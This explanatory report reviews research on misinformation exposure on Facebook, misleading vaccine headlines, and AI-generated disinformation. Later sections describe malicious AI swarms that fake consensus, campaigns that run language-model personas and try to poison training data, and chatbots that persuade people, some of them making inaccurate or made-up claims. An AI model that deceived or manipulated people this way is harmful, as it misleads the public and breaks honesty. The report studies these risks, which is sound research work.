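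For polarization, the equivalent margin with 8,000 in each half is about 0.03 standard deviations. That is close to the average yearly rise in the United States since 1978, judging by the estimates in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022). The experiment is good evidence against large, quick effects, but it can't rule out small ones that build up over many years.

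Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Warsaw that people who see such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out. That would explain why removing it changed so little, but not how they came to hold those views. Someone who has followed a conspiracy Page for five years may keep believing its claims after three months without it, even if the Page first convinced them.

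### Objections to the experiment

Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns that technology companies may use it to excuse themselves. He first objects that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Those partners published about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Matching software then applied their verdicts to other copies of the same claims, and Meta labeled about 180 million pieces of content that year. Anything this process missed counted as trustworthy, which could include state-backed influence operations, since they switch between accounts to avoid detection.

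Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues limit their claims to sources that "repeatedly publish misinformation", so the objection applies more to careless summaries of the study than to its own conclusions. But the objection does matter for the experiment, because undetected falsehoods stayed in both groups' feeds, so comparing the groups can't show whether those falsehoods changed anyone's mind.

A second objection concerns the emergency measures that Meta introduced around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) first raised it in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, against another experiment that the same project ran on the same dates. In that experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's normal, ranked feed than of the chronological one, which suggested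 that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from such content.

However, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranked feed during this period. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes some of them, based on a leaked congressional memo. For example, Facebook demoted posts that mentioned voter fraud, a measure that lasted until November 30. It also demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. If its software classified a post as hate speech or incitement to violence with 60% confidence, Facebook cut the post's distribution by 60%.

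In a separate Meta dataset of links shared at least 100 times, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after November 3. Temporary changes could therefore explain much of the algorithm's apparent benefit. Jackson reports that Guess and his co-authors stand by their results and say they had warned against simple readings. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

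The 2026 experiment is less vulnerable to this criticism. Both groups had the emergency measures, so the comparison was fair, but there was less untrustworthy content left to remove. If the 5.6 daily views on Facebook were already 24% below normal, the normal figure would be about 7.4, and the experiment, cutting views by the same percentage as it did, would have removed four posts a day instead of three. The difference may be smaller still, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began almost halfway through the experiment. Removing one extra post a day seems unlikely to have changed the result.

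The researchers removed only about three of the 250 Facebook posts that a participant saw each day, and people also got political information from television, friends and family. The reduction was much larger for the most exposed participants. If untrustworthy sources supply 14% of the 250 posts someone sees, that person sees 35 such posts a day, and a 54% cut removes about 19 of them. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among heavily exposed participants either, but the estimates for this group are the least precise.

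The participants were volunteers, and they may have differed from other users. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to another of the project's experiments agreed to take part. That experiment's control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active. Weighting can correct for differences like these, but not for whatever else made people willing to take part.

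Meta's involvement is a further concern, as it was in González-Bailón and colleagues' study from the same project. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from Meta and again had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the independent evaluator appointed by the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said that Meta had set the agenda. He also described the studies as rigorous and carefully checked. Because the researchers registered their outcomes in advance, the main risk is probably in the choice of questions.

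An experiment on individual feeds also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking systems which messages spread, and gradually change what they post. If Facebook demoted untrustworthy sources for all its users, their publishers would lose most of their audience, and some might give up or become more careful. Participants' friends would also see less of this content and have less of it to repeat. Removing posts from the feeds of about 8,000 people can't have these effects.

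The researchers allow for this in their conclusion. They say such changes are unlikely to have "immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs", and that their findings offer limited guidance on what would happen if a platform stopped fact-checking.

### A feed without reshares

Another of the project's experiments bears more directly on viral spread. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts, whether from friends, groups or Pages, from some participants' Facebook feeds for three months. These participants therefore saw almost nothing that had reached them through a cascade.

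The share of content from friends in participants' feeds fell by 10 percentage points, while more came from groups and Pages. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook, judging by Iyer's figures.

Guess and colleagues found that removing reshares had no significant effect on polarization, how accurately people judged factual claims, trust in the media or support for political violence. But people without reshares knew less about recent news, at least within the sample. Reshares include a lot of true news, which people can miss when all reshares are removed. Ugander similarly warned that indiscriminate limits on sharing would slow truth and falsehood alike.

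This helps show what the 2018 finding means in practice. Even if falsehoods gain more from resharing than true stories do, three months without reshares did not make people noticeably better informed. The earlier objections apply here too, because the study was short, used volunteers and left everyone else's feeds unchanged. Participants could also still hear a viral rumor from friends who had seen it.

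The chronological feed offers a test in the other direction, because it raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook by more than two-thirds. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization or knowledge there either. But the feed also cut uncivil content by almost half and made people spend much less time on Facebook, so the effects could have canceled each other out.

The project's most drastic experiment paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that the effects on polarization were close to zero. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left Facebook knew less general news and possibly believed less of the misinformation circulating online, as we would expect if Facebook spreads both news and misinformation.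 However, the overall effect on knowledge was not significant.

Research outside the Meta project has found similar results. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two large surveys of Americans, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. Each survey questioned the same people repeatedly and tracked their online activity. Garrett found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide, and it concerns social media use in general, most of which involves no misinformation.

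### True stories that mislead

The best evidence that Facebook posts did substantial harm concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Here the most damaging posts were mostly ones that fact-checkers had not flagged, and many were accurate. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) reasoned that a post can change behavior on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it. They therefore estimated its impact like this:

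impact = effect per view × number of views

According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), researchers first showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, true and false, and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025) gives the total number of participants as 18,725.

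A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health reliably predicted the headline's effect. The researchers then used language software and more ratings to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's figures for how many people had seen the link.

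Flagged misinformation did more harm per view, but it received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. A single *Chicago Tribune* article, whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

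The estimated effect of flagged posts is easy to check roughly. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that headlines with false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get it by 1.5 percentage points. Flagged posts received about 0.037 views for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. Multiplying these figures gives a fall of about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. They estimated a fall of 2.28 points, about 46 times as large, for unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines. The *Tribune* article had more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, so it could have matched their total impact with a sixth of their effect per view.

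Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen's rough estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged posts. That estimate is much less certain than the finding that views mattered more than falsity. It assumes that people scrolling through Facebook react to a headline as survey participants do, and that their intentions affect what they later do. The method also adds up the effects of separate views, but a tenth alarming headline may have less effect than the first.

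The 46-fold ratio is more reliable, because an error that shrinks every effect by the same proportion doesn't change it. The ratio would be smaller if each additional view had less effect than the one before, since people saw far more of the unflagged posts. But even if the unflagged posts had only a quarter of their estimated impact, that impact would still be more than ten times that of the flagged posts.

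Rizoiu cites the ratio as evidence of how much fact-checkers miss. It is evidence of how much misleading content they miss, but not of how much falsehood, because many of the unflagged posts were accurate. Views of websites with low credibility ratings are a better indication of undetected falsehood. These sites received 5.1% of the views, 17 times as many as flagged posts did, although some of their stories will have been true.

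Allen also says the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. The example fits the later experiment by Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, in which one-sided facts influenced people about as much as false claims did.

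Platforms can't treat such stories like hoaxes. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people discuss fake news, objects that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and institutions. It also argues that researchers should study how people use information in their social setting, instead of measuring the effect of one item on one isolated person. That would help explain why people respond as they do, but it would not estimate total harm. Allen, Watts and Rand acknowledge the conflict with free expression. Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline will give people a false impression, even if it is accurate.

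The vaccine estimates don't contradict the null results from the 2020 experiments. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed repeat offenders but left stories like the *Tribune*'s in place. An effect of 0.05 percentage points would also be far too small for an experiment with 16,000 people to detect, yet among 233 million users it would mean that more than 100,000 people no longer intended to get vaccinated. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, Allen therefore still sees important public health benefits in limiting misinformation. The subject may also matter, because in early 2021 the vaccines were new and many people hadn't decided about them, whereas most voters had known for years what they thought of Donald Trump.

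### What has changed since 2020

In January 2025, Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported, citing internal sources and a document, that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation. The company also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States that April. Meta had found in its own analyses that its software for spotting likely hoaxes could reduce their reach by more than 90%. At a 90% reduction, a hoax that reached 100,000 people under the old system could reach a million without it.

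Exposure to untrustworthy sources hasn't necessarily risen tenfold, because the 90% applies to hoaxes the software could recognize, and most exposure in 2020 came from sources people had chosen to follow. But the 1.1% comes from a platform that was working to keep it low, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure "could increase considerably" without formal enforcement.

Meta replaced the fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, which Meta's Oversight Board judged an inadequate substitute in March 2026. The strikes that defined an untrustworthy source in the 2020 data depended on the fact-checkers' ratings, so researchers could not repeat the measurement in the United States today, even with Meta's help.

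## Whether AI-made falsehood would reach more people

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured exposure in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The worry since then has been that AI makes falsehood cheap, falsehood outspreads truth, and falsehood will therefore flood people's feeds. But a false claim has several stages to get through before it reaches a reader. Someone has to produce it, an account has to post it, and other people usually have to pick it up before it appears on many screens. Roughly:

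total views = posts × (views from the author's followers + reposts × views per repost)

AI clearly increases the number of posts that someone can write. It is much less clear that it increases anything inside the brackets.

### From production to views

Producing disinformation used to take a lot of labor. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per employee per week. A language model can write that many in a minute. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says lower costs now allow many more companies to sell influence campaigns. The 2018 Twitter study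 has no bearing on production, because it compared posts that people had already written.

However, text that is easy to produce doesn't automatically get an audience. A new account has no followers, and most exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Large numbers of posts from strangers would have to reach people some other way.

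The 2018 finding gives some support to the worry that AI-made falsehoods would be widely reposted. If they spread like the false claims in that study, each would on average draw more reposts than a true claim. But in later samples, false claims had a much smaller advantage or spread less than true ones, and as Cowen pointed out, the average spread of existing falsehoods doesn't show how far an additional one would spread.

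### Supply and demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that a shortage of supply never limited the spread of misinformation. They say producing more would increase its spread only if people want more than they can find or if little of it exists now, and they see no sign of either. False posts are already plentiful and free, yet many go unnoticed and the average internet user sees very few. Conspiracy theories are about as easy to find in one country as in another but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than availability. Reaching people remains expensive, and AI that writes text doesn't make it cheaper.

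In the invented network from the previous section, true posts got 1,470,000 views in all. Suppose AI increases the number of false posts there from 20 to 200.

| | Before AI | Ten times the posts, one-eighth of the reach | Ten times the posts, same reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False posts | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Average views per false post | 1,200 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Views of false posts | 24,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
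| Share of all views | 1.6% | 2.0% | 14.0% |

In the middle column, ten times as many posts get only 1.25 times as many views. If the original 20 posts keep their audience, the 180 new ones get about 33 views each. The skeptics expect a result like this, while people who fear a flood of AI-made falsehood expect one closer to the last column.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that people have limited attention. This is true, but it doesn't protect them from falsehood in particular. If users of the invented network had time for only the original 1,494,000 views, every post in the last column would lose some of its audience, but false posts would still get 14% of the views. The skeptics therefore need a reason why the extra false posts would do badly, such as weak demand for them or a shortage of followers.

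On quality, the skeptics point out that Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, yet crude ones remain common because they work. They add that misinformation is so rare that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh reliable content. But misinformation could do harm without reaching that threshold. Vaccine falsehoods on Facebook, though rarely seen, may have put more than 100,000 people off vaccination, and doubling their views could put off a similar number again.

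Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the question after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote. They conclude that the predicted damage from AI did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to mislead mattered far more. They concede that cheap, high-quality content probably benefits people who spread misinformation more than it benefits newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and use AI cautiously. But they don't think this changes much, since most people get their news from a few sources they trust and would rarely see the extra material.

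The argument is convincing for the places it describes. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have a stronger effect when little other information about a subject is available, though they doubt that it would do better than other content even then. The elections are evidence against dramatic effects but not against small ones, and they could not test networks of AI accounts that run for months with little supervision.

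### AI accounts that imitate a crowd

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that such networks would be different. *Science* published the article in 2026, and its 22 authors include Menczer, Pennycook and Rand, who know the evidence on misinformation. The article defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

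In the skeptics' account, each new post has to find its own audience. A swarm could also supply the early audience, because its accounts can like, repost and agree with one another. A claim would then look popular before any real person had shared it. Ranking algorithms might show it to more people, who might share it because others apparently had. This could happen even if true and false posts normally spread equally well, so the argument doesn't depend on the 2018 finding.

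The branching model gives a rough estimate of how many real reposts fake ones could bring in. If each repost produces R further reposts on average, one extra repost eventually leads to R / (1 − R) more. Ten fake reposts would therefore bring in about 90 real ones if R is 0.9, but only about 7 if R is 0.4. This assumes that the fake accounts have as many real followers as ordinary users who share the post. Fake accounts with no real followers would bring in no real reposts, unless the platform's algorithm counts their reposts as a sign of popularity.

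A swarm could also change minds without increasing the number of views. Agreement among fifty strangers is some evidence that an opinion is right if they reached it independently, but fifty accounts run by one operator count as only one opinion. Schroeder and colleagues expect people who can't tell the difference to give the apparent consensus too much weight. That would raise the effect per view in Allen, Watts and Rand's formula.

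Some of the harms the article describes need almost no audience. A swarm could harass one journalist until she stopped writing. Operators could also publish material mainly to get it into language models' training data, hoping that chatbots will later repeat it. The article cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites, which has few human visitors and copies its content across hundreds of domains. Counting views on social media would miss both kinds of harm.

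Schroeder and colleagues present the dangers as conditional, and one of their predictions, if it came true, would limit the reach of AI swarms. They write that if AI posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification and existing fame. This would be bad for ordinary people who want to be heard, but it would also make it harder for thousands of unknown AI accounts to reach anyone.

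The two sides also draw different lessons from the Russian operation of 2016. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human labor, which AI could remove. But when so few people see most of an operation's content, it seems to lack an audience more than it lacks posts. On Facebook the same operation reached an estimated 126 million users, so human staff could already find a large audience, though reach is weak evidence of influence. The deceptive networks of 2020 also reached most of their audience through real people who reshared their posts. AI would make the most difference if its accounts were much better at getting real people to do this, which Schroeder and colleagues suggest but can't yet show.

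*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the argument to Africa, where the skeptics have less evidence. It too warns about manufactured consensus as well as the volume of false content, and it describes swarms entering online communities as a plausible scenario, not something researchers have observed.

### Simulated campaigns

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network to study such campaigns. Language models played 10,000 ordinary users and, in half the runs, 1,000 campaign accounts. The researchers completed 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two designs and measured how much further the simulated users' beliefs moved when the campaign was present.

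About half of the simulated users came into contact with a campaign account, but they passed on little of its content. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by 0.13 each and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. All three shifts were statistically significant.

These numbers apply only to the simulation. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a formula then turned that judgment into a change of belief. The researchers therefore assumed that exposure could change beliefs, and the results show how much it did so under that assumption. In the public-institutions runs, 90% of the exposures that the system processed changed a simulated user's belief. Real people's beliefs barely changed when researchers altered their feeds for three months in 2020. The simulation also had one campaign account for every ten users.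 At that ratio, a campaign would have needed about 23 million fake accounts among Facebook's US users in 2020. Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the *Science* article, write that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". They offer the system as a way to test assumptions about campaigns and practice defending against them.

In a much simpler model, the success of a flood of propaganda depends on how the audience divides its attention. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, simulated 50 agents who gossiped about one another's honesty. One agent always lied and tried to convince the whole network that it was honest. It succeeded when the others kept returning to familiar topics, because they heard about the liar again and again. When they chose topics at random, the liar's influence collapsed in every type of network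 the researchers tried. Kainz and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether real people could choose topics this way.

### AI-generated misinformation on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note that called it misleading and that other volunteers had rated helpful. A language model read the notes and identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) that they described as AI-generated.

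The AI-generated posts did spread further than the other misleading ones:

| | Difference before controls | Difference after controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |

The controls cover the subject and tone of the post, whether it had an image or video, the month, and the author's followers, account age and verified status. Without these controls, AI-generated posts made up 7.3% of the posts in the sample and received about 10% of the views.

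AI-generated posts have a modest advantage in these data, and it doesn't seem to come from being more believable. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how believable each post was, and it put 77% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the others. They told the model that volunteers had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered its ratings for both groups. AI-generated posts were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment (19% compared with 10%) and less likely to be about politics or health. Many people may have shared striking fake pictures because they were fun to look at.

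The comparison covers only misleading posts, so it can't show whether AI-made falsehood spreads more than the truth. In the earlier Birdwatch data, misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than tweets that volunteers judged not misleading. If AI-generated misleading tweets had a 16% advantage over other misleading tweets in that data, they would still get about 27% fewer retweets than those judged not misleading. The samples come from different years and used different rules, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

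This sample also favors widely seen posts, which are more likely to get notes and enough ratings. Its average post had about 2 million views. A post counts as AI-generated only if somebody recognized it as AI, so a false paragraph pasted from a chatbot would probably count as ordinary misinformation. The 7.3% is therefore likely too low for AI-written text. Only 13% of the AI-generated posts had no images or videos, so the figures on spread mostly describe AI pictures and videos.

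### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the website DC Weekly began to use AI. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a campaign with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, such as the Russian state outlet RT. It then switched to articles rewritten by an OpenAI language model, some of which still contained remarks by the model that revealed its use.

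The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. It also drew on more sources and covered a wider range of subjects. The site may have changed in other ways at the same time, and the Israel-Hamas war began less than three weeks after the switch. However, the site's greater focus on guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

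To find out whether the articles had become less effective, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

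AI thus let the site publish more without any measurable loss of quality. This is good evidence about production, but the study did not compare the site's audience before and after the switch, so it can't show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers. The site's articles had also taken little work to produce before the switch, since it copied other people's work.

The campaign behind DC Weekly used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, some of them members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. Wack and colleagues think the site's thousands of other articles served mainly to make it look like a real news outlet. If so, AI helped by making a few chosen falsehoods look credible rather than by flooding feeds, and counting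 posts would not measure that effect.

### Campaigns caught in 2026

OpenAI regularly reports on covert campaigns that have used its models. The clearest evidence about reach in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes from accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

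OpenAI concludes that the size of the accounts probably mattered more than the AI text. Six tweets is a very small sample, and follower count doesn't fully explain the difference in reach, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views. Still, this is close to a natural experiment, because the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt and their reach varied enormously.

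The table gives the outcomes of several campaigns described in OpenAI's reports. The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6 (highest).

| Campaign | Reach that OpenAI found | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments linked to Rybar | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High 3 |
| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers, but some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
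| Criticism of the US and its allies in Africa | About 3,000 followers for one Page, but articles on several African news sites | Low 4 |
| Two campaigns from China on US technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |

The two campaigns with the highest ratings got little attention on social media. They earned those ratings by getting articles onto established news sites, which already had an audience. Their reach depended mainly on editors picking up the articles, rather than on many users reposting something surprising.

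The last row comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes one campaign that blamed AI data centers for higher electricity bills and another that attacked US tariffs. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

More staff did not guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports mentioned hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead anyway. By late November 2025, none of the campaign videos that OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. Moderation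 may explain part of this failure, because the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Meta saw similar results in an earlier Russian operation, Doppelganger, which also experimented with AI. Meta called it the largest and most persistent covert operation from Russia since 2017, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Meta's analysts saw real users do little to amplify the operation's fake news outlets.

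The evidence so far supports the skeptics on reach, but it has a serious gap. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and the ones it misses may be more skillful. It also sees little of what people do with models that run on their own computers, and the Chinese user's reports said the operators used such models. Nor is OpenAI a neutral observer of every campaign, since the two in its June report attacked AI data centers and, through a related network of accounts, OpenAI itself.

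New cases keep appearing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel. Meanwhile, fewer people in the US government are looking for such campaigns. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

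## Whether AI persuasion depends on posts going viral

The covert campaigns in OpenAI's reports needed followers or a news site to find an audience. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't need either, because it succeeds if it changes that person's mind, even if nobody else sees the conversation. Each conversation is in effect a cascade of size one, so we can learn very little about it from evidence on whether false posts get more reposts than true ones.

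The effect on public opinion depends on three other things:

lasting impact = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

This is Allen, Watts and Rand's formula for vaccine headlines, with a term added for how much of the effect lasts. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100,000 people and raises their support for a policy by 10 percentage points. That makes 10,000 new supporters, or 4,000 if 40% of the effect lasts. A post that raised support by 0.1 points would need 10 million viewers to gain the initial 10,000. Conversations could therefore matter even with a fairly small audience, if the effect per person is that large.

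### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

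Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that had only their later training to set them apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's cooperation. Tailoring the argument to the person, which is often the focus of fears about AI persuasion, added only about 0.4 points.

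GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive when it chatted with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. But Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, and a difference of about three points is easy to miss in a small sample.

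People are harder to move when they are choosing between famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Polskie Radio reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. These shifts were about four times as large as those from video ads in earlier experiments.

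The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. David Rand, a senior author, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote. The supplement by Lin and colleagues suggests a more modest effect in Canada. Support for Mark Carney was 8.4 points higher among people who had talked to his chatbot than among those who had talked to the one for his rival, Pierre Poilievre, but that gap combines the effects of both chatbots. Carney's chatbot raised his support by 5.0 points, and Poilievre's raised his by 7.2 when it could use facts. If both campaigns reached the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

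*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the latest models were more persuasive than such ads.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Ordinary participants moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

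Another team led by Hackenburg studied petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. They increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who did not. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. A campaign could therefore gain from AI by getting sympathetic people to act, even if it changed no one's mind.

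### More claims, true or false

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

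They also tended to make the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the fact-heavy strategy and 78% with other strategies. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

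Either the extra falsehoods or the number of claims could explain why these conversations worked so well. To separate the two, the researchers told one model to use made-up information, and it persuaded no better. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, which is stronger evidence that the number mattered. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

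The contest with debaters supports the same conclusion. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. This doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer claims, because the AI's messages were also shorter and slower. But the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

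Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the partner's share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). In Fay and colleagues' experiments with human writers and GPT-3.5, readers rated false messages as less truthful, which may explain why truthful messages did better there. Truthful messages don't have that advantage when people fail to notice the false ones.

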